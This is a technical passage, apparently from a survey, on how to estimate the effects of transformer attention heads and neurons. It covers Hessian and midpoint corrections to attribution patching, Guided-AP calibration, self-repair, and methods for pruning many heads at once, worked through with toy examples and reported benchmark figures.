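1. Set s = δ/K and start a running total at zero.
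2. For k = 1 to K, set the activation to a + (k − 1)s, run the model from there, and compute the gradient gₖ and the product Hₖs.
3. Add gₖ · s + ½ s · Hₖs to the total.

With two steps, the toy gate goes from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0. The first step starts at a margin of 4 and adds 0.0180 from the gradient term and 0.0088 from the curvature term. The second starts at a margin of 3, where the loss is steeper, and adds 0.0474 and 0.0226. The two steps give a total estimate of 0.0968, and five steps give 0.1066. The bound on the error is proportional to 1/K², where K is the number of steps.

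Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that a single gradient also removes the second-order error if one takes it halfway along the patch. Write f(t) for the metric when a fraction t of the patch is in place, and expand both ends around the middle:

f(1) = f(½) + ½f′(½) + ⅛f″(½) + f‴(½)/48 + …

f(0) = f(½) − ½f′(½) + ⅛f″(½) − f‴(½)/48 + …

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the f″ terms and leaves f′(½) + f‴(½)/24. The midpoint gradient, f′(½), therefore has a leading error of f‴/24, while the one-step Hessian correction has a leading error of f‴/6, four times as large. In the two-head example, the midpoint gradient gives 0.0949.

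Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives an error of about f‴/12 in the opposite direction. Adding one third of that average to two thirds of the midpoint value therefore cancels the third-order error too. In the example, (0.1372 + 2 × 0.0949)/3 = 0.1090, almost exactly the measured 0.1088.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the midpoint gradient on the last state of the residual stream, after which most models apply only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits. Each model's median error was between 0.05% and 3.8% of the total effect. On test sets that contained every prompt pair in both directions, the errors from the ends and from the midpoint had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases. An early head's output passes through many more nonlinear steps, so these results don't carry over directly to heads.

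A saturated softmax is a harder test. These are the estimated changes in an attention weight when a patch moves the token's score:

| Score before and after | Measured | First-order | One Hessian step | Five steps | Midpoint gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.098 | −0.920 | −0.840 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.206 | −0.991 | −3.000 |

One Hessian step recovers little because the curvature at a score of 6 is nearly as small as the slope. The midpoint gradient gives a good estimate in the first row, but in the second row the midpoint is on the steepest part of the curve, so the estimated change is impossible.

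### Corrected errors for heads

Zhang and Wang report these errors for the top five heads, in percent:

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
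| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The correction works well on names in most models. Pythia-410M is the exception, which Zhang and Wang attribute to activation changes too large for a single Taylor expansion. In that model, correcting in one step overshoots and more than doubles the error, while correcting in five steps brings the error somewhat below its uncorrected value.

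Curvature probably doesn't explain the remaining errors on facts. With enough steps, integrated gradients along one head's own path must converge to the measured effect, so Zhang and Wang treat it as the ceiling on accuracy. Yet its error is still 41% on Gemma-2-2B and 64% on Pythia-410M. The five-step correction should converge to the same effect, but it leaves almost the same errors. On Pythia-410M's name task, going from 10 to 35 steps of integrated gradients didn't reduce the error either (17.3% and 18.5%). Because the two methods give similar results that differ from the measurement, they have probably converged on some other quantity. The patch they integrate may differ in some detail from the patch the researchers measured. If so, the small gains on facts are weak evidence against second-order corrections.

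According to the paper's text, one step cuts the top-five error on attention heads by 72–90%. Only one of its 14 settings shows a reduction that large, and that setting, the greater-than task on Gemma-2-2B, has the tokenisation problem. The error falls by 4–62% in twelve others and rises in one. The 72–90% range comes from a different measure, the median error over all heads and prompts in a general sweep. By that measure, the error fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Pythia-410M's top five heads on factual prompts, it fell only from 68.7% to 65.6%.

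The heads' rankings change less than the magnitudes of their estimates. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small rises from 27th under attribution patching to 12th, although its new estimate of 0.404 is still about half the measured effect. On the greater-than task in the same model, the share of the true top five heads that the estimates identify rises from 70.1% to 72.5% with one step and 83.2% with five, but Kendall's τ over all heads barely changes.

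Zhang and Wang also used five-step scores to choose circuits on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. These circuits beat those from plain edge attribution patching and from integrated gradients on both metrics in five of six settings. More accurate edge effects may not fully explain this improvement. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the five-step scores had a CPR of 1.76, higher than the 1.21 Edin and colleagues report for exact edge patching, although the two evaluations may not be fully comparable.

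### A score for unreliable estimates

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, for which higher values mean less reliable estimates:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|)

A score of 0.1 means the second-order term is a tenth of the estimate, while a score near 1 means this term could double the estimate or cancel it. In the two-head example, R is 0.0353/0.0360, or 0.98. The actual error is twice the estimate because the remainder is as large as the second-order term. L4H11 has a score of 1.32 and an actual error of 3.4 times its estimate. So the score can identify a bad estimate but understate its error.

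In 3,600 measurements on heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, but 64% of the flags were false alarms. The area under the detection curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Zhang and Wang grouped components into quarters by the length of the patch or by the size of the true effect, the area exceeded 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest.

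They recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. On GPT-2 Small's name task, they report 97% of the full benefit with 28% of the computation. That reduction in computation is doubtful, because the correction is half of the δᵀHδ in the score's numerator, so correcting an estimate takes only one addition once the score is known. Leaving out the corrections below the threshold also loses accuracy. Correcting only the heads above a threshold of 0.3 reduces the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 72% and 90% for correcting every head. The score makes more sense for choosing which heads to patch exactly.

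### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from the network after the patched component, and that earlier corrections are inadequate because they use only local curvature. The first claim is true almost by construction for a head's output, because most transformers add this output to the residual stream, so all the curvature must come from later steps.

The evidence for the second claim comes from MLP neurons. Let z be a neuron's input and f its activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the second derivative of the metric with respect to z was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), with a correlation of 0.04 between the two. Correcting the estimate with ½f″(z)δ² gave errors above 750%. But the chain rule gives

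d²M/dz² = f″(z) · dM/df + f′(z)² · d²M/df²

The local term is f″(z) times the downstream gradient dM/df, but the test leaves that gradient out, so the comparison depends on the units of the metric. Multiplying the metric by ten multiplies the left side by ten but doesn't change f″(z). A fair test would compare the two terms on the right. The local term probably matters a lot for neurons, since the errors were much larger for patches before the activation function than for patches after it.

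Neither of the earlier corrections uses f″(z) in this way. The query-key fix also uses gradients from the rest of the network, and the self-repair that *GIM* (2025) corrects for depends on several attention scores at once. Zhang and Wang leave the query-key fix out of their main table because it works at a different granularity, and it wouldn't have changed the scores of head outputs. In Zhang and Wang's smaller comparison over all of Pythia-410M's heads, one Hessian step reduced the error from 4.4% to 1.0%, more than GIM or their own version of Kramár and colleagues' method did. The query-key fix is the better choice for a query or key that feeds a saturated softmax. It gives the exact change of −0.878 in the table above, while one Hessian step gives −0.098.

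### Cost compared with exact patching

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for each Hessian step and one for each step of integrated gradients. At ten passes per head, the five-step Hessian correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine model-task pairs, and the Hessian correction was better on the other two. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and call this infeasible. But they report results on the same model for the five-step correction, which by their count needs the same number of backward passes.

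Activation patching measures a single head's effect exactly with one forward pass. Ten steps of integrated gradients take about as much computation as 30 forward passes per head. A midpoint gradient needs a half-patched run for each head, which takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

One Hessian step can be faster than exact patching only if all the heads share the extra backward pass. Zhang and Wang do this by multiplying the Hessian by the changes in all the heads at once, then reading off each head's part of the result. This takes 1.1 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.4 for plain attribution patching. But each head's estimate then includes cross terms with the other heads. For example, if four heads each add 1 to the toy margin, removing one raises the loss by 0.0304. A separate Hessian product for that head gives an estimate of 0.0268, while the shared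 product gives 0.0533.

Zhang and colleagues timed separate products against exact patching. On the heads of Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. They also compared several methods on the 14,336 neurons in single MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B. On the name task, the total error as a share of the total effect was:

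| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One Hessian step on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five Hessian steps on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five Hessian steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly.

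### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Guided-AP relies on the errors of attribution patching having a pattern. On one prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so a small sample can reveal a shift that improves the rest. With 256 exact patches per layer, the procedure is:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and patch eight components from each group.
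3. Take the median of these 64 errors (measured effect minus estimate) and add it to every estimate that has no exact measurement.
4. Use the other 192 patches on the components with the largest estimates, and replace those estimates with the measured effects.

In the two-head example, patching head 1 shows that its estimate is 0.0728 too low. Adding this error to head 2's estimate gives 0.1088, the correct value. But if the heads contribute 3 and 1 to the margin, the error for the larger head is 0.2411, and adding it to the smaller head's estimate gives 0.2591 instead of 0.0304. The sampled components therefore have to be representative of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

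On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of exact patching of the largest estimates in the same time. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it was 11% to 24% lower. All of these tests used neurons. The method is less useful for heads, since GPT-2 Small has 144 of them and 256 patches would be more than enough to measure every one.

### Guided-AP across prompts

The version that Zhang and colleagues tested on heads uses a different pattern, in which the same head tends to have a similar error on every prompt of a task. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each model and task, starting with the largest estimates on each prompt. They then averaged each head's errors and added the result to its average estimate over 100 new prompts, where they used no exact measurements. The change in the error of the average effects was:

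| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Names | +5% | +52% |

Only the two reductions on facts and the 52% increase were statistically significant. The calibration measurements covered 13% to 18% of the heads on facts, and the other heads kept their original estimates.

Subtracting a correction improves a head's average estimate only if the correction has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. Measuring only the prompts with large estimates can produce a correction that fails this condition. Suppose a head's error is 0.3 on the tenth of prompts where its estimate is large and zero on the rest. Its average error is 0.03, but calibrating on those prompts alone gives a correction of 0.3, which changes the average error to −0.27. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection bias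 explains the failure on names.

They also used past errors to choose which heads to patch on new prompts. This requires the size of a head's errors regardless of sign, because an error that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 averages zero but is large on every prompt. On the name task with 16 patches per prompt, choosing heads this way lowered the error by 12% on Qwen3-8B and raised it by 29% on Qwen2.5-7B, relative to exact patching of the heads with the largest estimates. Both methods used the same total compute, projected over 10,000 prompts.

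Calibration is worth the extra computation only in analyses that cover many prompts. In the settings where correcting the averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for that computation. At 100 prompts, spending the same computation on exact patching was better in every setting. Kramár and colleagues used 120 prompt pairs for the name task, well below the projected range.

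## Removing many heads at once

The corrections so far are meant to estimate the effect of changing one head while the others stay in place, but pruning removes dozens or hundreds of heads together. The first-order estimate for a group of heads is the sum of their individual estimates, but the measured effect of removing the group is not the sum of the effects measured by removing each head alone.

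### Cross terms

In the two-head example, the rises in loss are:

| | Head 1 removed | Head 2 removed | Sum of the two | Both removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.0360 | 0.0360 | 0.0719 | 0.0719 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.0713 | 0.0713 | 0.1426 | 0.2132 |
| Measured | 0.1088 | 0.1088 | 0.2176 | 0.6750 |

Even exact measurements of each head account for less than a third of the joint effect. The second-order estimate for both heads is larger than the sum of its two single-head estimates because it has an extra term for the pair. With dᵢ = 1 for a removed head and 0 for a remaining one,

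L(1 − d) − L(1) ≈ −Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢdᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

The last sum contains the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Kwon and colleagues ignore these entries in their first search, then approximate the ones within a layer. Here H₁₂ is 4p(1 − p), or 0.0707, while the measured interaction is 0.4574. The exact interaction is the average of ∂²L/∂ξ₁∂ξ₂ over all combinations of gate values between 0 and 1. That derivative is 0.0707 with both gates open and 1 with both closed, so its value at the intact model greatly underestimates the interaction.

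If the loss is a function ℓ of the margin z, each off-diagonal entry has two parts:

Hᵢⱼ = ℓ″(z) (∂z/∂ξᵢ)(∂z/∂ξⱼ) + ℓ′(z) ∂²z/∂ξᵢ∂ξⱼ

The first part comes from the curvature of the loss. It is positive when both heads push the margin in the same direction, even if they don't interact inside the network. Using the margin as the metric removes this part, and the effects of the two toy heads then add exactly, with a change of −2 from removing each head alone and −4 from removing both.

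The second part comes from interactions inside the network. The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses if one head can substitute for another, and smaller if each head needs the other to work. Suppose one head finds the right token and another copies it, and together they add 3ξ₁ξ₂ to the margin. Removing either head lowers the margin by 3, and so does removing both. The first-order estimates are exact for each head but sum to −6, twice the joint effect.

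### Evidence from real models

In trained models, redundancy seems to be more common. Choi and colleagues' random removals from BERT give a simple test of whether effects add up, because the heads removed later are no more important on average than those removed earlier. Removing 10% of the heads lowered the average score by 1.13 points. If effects added up, removing 30% would lower it by about 3.4 points and removing 50% by about 5.7. The measured losses were 7.2 and 17.0 points. Some of this excess may come from the metric, because accuracy doesn't change until a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

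Michel and colleagues' translation model shows a similar gap within single layers. In the second encoder layer, removing any one of the 16 heads changed the translation score by between 0.00 and +0.20. These changes add up to a gain of at least 0.92 for any 15 heads, but the score fell by 0.16 when Michel and colleagues kept only the best head. In the first encoder layer, the single-head changes add up to a fall of at most 0.51 for any 15 heads, but the smallest measured fall from removing 15 was 1.31. These sums are rough because most of the single-head changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

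### Heads that take over from other heads

Part of the redundancy comes from self-repair. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name task. These heads take over some of the copying when ablation removes the heads that normally do it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar effect between layers and named it the Hydra effect.

Neither result showed how general self-repair is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on the full training distribution instead of a single task, and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, and its strength varied a lot between prompts. On some prompts, later components compensated for more than the lost direct effect.

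Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair besides backup heads. One is rescaling by the final normalisation, and the other is a small number of neurons that normally write against the head's output and stop when the head is removed. Edin and colleagues later added a third, the softmax inside a single head. It is less clear why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer refines a running prediction, in which case later layers would naturally correct earlier errors.

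A gradient includes any compensation that starts as soon as the head begins to weaken. For example, Edin and colleagues point out that ordinary gradients capture rescaling by the normalisation layer. A gradient misses compensation that starts only after a large change, such as that from a backup head whose attention stays saturated until the main head is almost entirely removed.

Suppose a main head with gate ξ₁ adds 2ξ₁ to the logit difference, and a backup head with gate ξ₂ fully replaces it when it is removed. One kind of backup adds 2ξ₂(1 − ξ₁), so its contribution grows as soon as the main gate starts to close. Another kind adds nothing until the main gate is half closed, then rises to 2ξ₂ as the gate closes the rest of the way.

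| Change in logit difference | Backup responds at once | Backup responds late |
|---|---|---|
| Main head removed, estimate | 0 | −2 |
| Main head removed, measured | 0 | 0 |
| Backup removed, estimate and measured | 0 | 0 |
| Both removed, sum of estimates | 0 | −2 |
| Both removed, measured | −2 | −2 |

With the late backup, the gradient correctly estimates the effect of removing both heads, but not of removing the main head alone. The reverse is true with the immediate backup, where the cross term would recover the missed joint effect because ∂²M/∂ξ₁∂ξ₂ is −2. The cross term would add nothing for the late backup, which has no effect on any derivative at the intact model.

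### Gradient order against single-ablation order

Michel and colleagues found that, in both models they tested, pruning heads in order of gate gradient worked better than pruning them in order of single-head ablation effect. This is surprising because they measured the ablation effects on the same test data they used to judge the pruned models, which gave the ablation order an advantage, while they computed the gradients on other data.

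Late compensation could explain the result. A head with a backup looks unimportant in a single ablation but can keep a high gate gradient, so the gradient order removes it later. There are at least three other explanations, however, and the experiment doesn't separate them:

- Translation scores and accuracy are coarse measures. Few of the single-head effects were significant, so noise must have decided much of the ablation order. It wasn't all noise, since the effects on two different test sets had a correlation above 0.5.
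- The gradient score uses absolute values, while the ablation order apparently used signed changes, which worked badly for Molchanov and colleagues even with exact measurements.
- Michel and colleagues divided the gradient scores by each layer's norm, which stops the order from emptying one layer early.

Ablating heads in order of the absolute change in loss would be a fairer comparison, but it could still fail. Suppose heads A and B do the same job, so removing either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 1.0. Heads C and D work independently, and removing them raises the loss by 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. The exact single-head scores are then 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads, A and B, raises the loss by 1.0, the largest increase for any pair, while removing A and C would raise it by only 0.1. The ranking fails because B's score, though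 exact, is for a model that still has A, and it no longer applies once A is removed.

### Rescoring after each removal

The obvious remedy is to rescore the heads after each removal. In the four-head example, B's score rises to 1.0 after A is removed, so C is the next head to remove. Gradient scores also change. In the two-head example, removing head 1 raises head 2's first-order score from 0.0360 to 0.2384, although the measured effect of removing head 2 is now 0.5662.

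Rescoring doesn't guarantee the best set. Suppose two heads work only as a pair, so removing one raises the loss by 0.5 and removing both raises it by the same amount. Removing each of two other heads raises the loss by 0.3. The procedure removes the second two, raising the loss by 0.6, although removing the first two would have raised it by only 0.5.

*Greedy-Gnorm* rescores the remaining heads after every removal, using the product of each head's query, key and value gradient norms. It differentiates the size of the model's output vector instead of the loss. This needs no labels, but a head can score highly for changing the logits in ways that don't affect the answer. Multiplying the norms also means that a head with saturated attention, whose query and key gradients are close to zero, has its score pulled towards zero however much its values matter.

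In the first experiment, removing one head changed the query gradients in other layers as well as its own. This supports rescoring in principle, though not every change in a gradient changes the ranking. The pruned models then performed as follows, with the numbers of heads worked out from the reported parameter counts:

| Model | Heads left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 27 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
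| XLM-RoBERTa | 39 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |
| RoBERTa | 139 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| ALBERT | 9 of 12 | 84.48% | 77.76% |

ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so removing a head removes it from every layer. Each model has a different task, so the rows aren't comparable.

These results don't show how much rescoring helps, because none of the comparison methods used the same gradient score computed once.

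### Shapley values

Another remedy is to measure each head in many partly pruned models and average the results. A head's Shapley value, from game theory, is its average contribution when heads are added to the model one at a time in random order. Each of the two toy heads has a Shapley value of (0.1088 + 0.5662)/2 = 0.3375. As with integrated gradients over a whole layer, the values add up to the full joint effect.

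In the four-head example, A and B score 0.5 each, because each comes before the other in half of the orderings. The method no longer treats both as useless. But it removes C and D, for a loss of 0.4, when removing A and C would have lost 0.1. A Shapley value averages a head's effect over models with every number of heads, while an engineer who removes exactly two heads needs its effect when about two are removed.

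Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used these values to find heads that make a multilingual model worse in a particular language. Exact values for N heads require 2^N evaluations, so they sampled random orders and took two shortcuts. They stopped each order once fewer than half the heads remained, which also makes the scores more relevant to light pruning. And they stopped sampling a head once they were reasonably sure that it wasn't harmful, using the bound

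|sample mean − true mean| ≤ σ√(2 ln(3/δ)/t) + 3R ln(3/δ)/t

where t is the number of samples, σ their standard deviation, R the range of possible values and δ the allowed chance of error. With their settings (R = 1 and δ = 0.1), the second term is 10.2/t. It alone stays above one percentage point of accuracy until a head has about 1,020 samples.

They fine-tuned XLM-R, a model with 144 heads, on English data only. For each language they measured accuracy on 512 examples and removed the heads with reliably negative values. Averaged over 15 languages, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was:

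| Heads removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Random | 70.1% |
| Lowest gate gradient | 74.1% |
| Negative Shapley value | 75.2% |

Within a given language, each method removed the same amount, equivalent to 4 to 9 heads. The largest gain was in Chinese part-of-speech tagging, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing the same number by gate gradient lowered it to 48.9%.

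Held and Yang's result is good evidence for signed scores, because the goal was to remove harmful heads and an absolute gate gradient can't distinguish those from helpful ones. It is weaker evidence that averaging over partly pruned models matters. They didn't test signed single-head ablations, which might have found many of the same heads. They also removed few heads, so interactions between heads had less chance to affect the outcome than in heavy pruning.

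### Learning which heads to keep

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, use training to choose the whole set of heads to keep. The user sets the number of heads in the set, K, and each head has a learnable score. At every training step, the method adds random noise to the scores and turns them into gates through K rounds of softmax. Each round lowers the scores of heads that earlier rounds selected, and a head's gate is the sum of its K softmax weights.

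Suppose the noisy scores are 2, 1 and 0, and K = 2. At a temperature of 1, the gates are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. At 0.1, they are almost exactly 1, 1 and 0. The temperature starts high, so that every head receives a useful gradient, and falls gradually until only K heads are effectively active. The gradients therefore come from models that already lack most of the other heads, so they can reflect the importance of a head whose backup is missing.

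Li and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In the first, they froze a trained model and spent one extra epoch learning only the head scores. They compared this with a version of Michel and colleagues' method that recomputes its scores during pruning and uses the same number of gradient computations. In the second, they trained the scores and the model's weights together. They report better results than earlier methods in both settings, especially when few heads remain.

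Li and colleagues' method kept about 80% accuracy on MNLI with more than 90% of the heads removed. Hao and colleagues' attribution ranking, without any retraining, gave about 60% accuracy with a tenth of the heads left. Li and colleagues conclude that Michel and colleagues greatly underestimated how many heads a transformer can lose. That is true if the remaining weights can adapt, but pruning without retraining is a better test of how well a method selects heads, because retraining also measures what the model can relearn.

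### A bound on the joint loss

Choi and colleagues' bound on the loss covers any set of removed heads, so it offers a theoretical reason for adding up single-head scores after all:

rise in average loss ≤ Σ I_h + (β/2) Σ ‖A_h‖²

Both sums run over the removed heads. I_h is the average absolute gate gradient, A_h is the head's output before the output projection, and β is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the combined outputs of the heads. For a two-way choice, β is replaced by its highest possible value, ‖W_O‖²/4, where ‖W_O‖ is the largest factor by which the layer's output matrix can stretch a vector. A tighter version uses each head's own block of that matrix.

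The toy model is easy to check against all three. Here are the results for removing everything from a margin of 4, when two heads contribute 2 each and when four heads contribute 1 each:

| | Two heads | Four heads |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rise in loss | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Bound with β at the intact model | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Bound with the highest possible β | 2.072 | 2.072 |
| Bound with separate blocks | 1.072 | 0.572 |

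The first version equals the second-order estimate here and isn't a valid bound, because the curvature grows as the heads are removed. The second version holds but is three times too high. The third fails with four heads because it adds up the squared outputs and leaves out the cross terms. When several heads write in the same direction, the square of their sum is larger than the sum of their squares.

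Removing the lowest-scoring heads nearly minimises the bound only if the curvature term is negligible. Choi and colleagues argue that it is, but their argument holds only if the gradients stay well away from zero. In the toy model, the curvature term in the valid bound is 28 times the sum of the scores, and this ratio grows as the model becomes more confident.

The proof also assumes that the removed heads feed the logits directly and that the remaining heads keep their original outputs, so it leaves out all interactions between layers in a real model, including self-repair. The pruning results support the score better than the bound does.

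### The cost for a thousand heads

Suppose an engineer wants to remove 500 of a model's 1,000 heads. Below, one unit of compute is a forward pass over the calibration data, and a backward pass counts as two.

| Method | Approximate units |
|---|---|
| Gate gradients, computed once | 3 |
| Gate gradients, recomputed every 50 removals | 30 |
| Learning the set for one epoch | 600 |
| Every head ablated once | 1,000 |
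| Gate gradients, recomputed after every removal | 1,500 |
| Full Hessian of the gates | 4,000 |
| Single ablations, repeated after every removal | 375,000 |
| Every pair of heads ablated | 500,000 |
| Shapley values with 1,000 samples per head | 1,000,000 |

The epoch figure assumes 200 times as much training data as calibration data, and the Hessian figure counts two backward passes per head. Held and Yang's early stopping would reduce the Shapley figure by an amount that depends on how quickly the heads are found to be harmless.

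When removing 500 heads, rescoring with gradients after every removal, as Greedy-Gnorm does, takes more computation than ablating each head once. Rescoring every 50 removals takes a fiftieth of the computation and still updates the scores ten times. Exact measurement takes less computation at the end than during the search, because checking a finished set of removals requires only one run of the pruned model over the evaluation data. An engineer can therefore build several candidate sets from different gradient scores, test each pruned model on held-out data, and keep the best.
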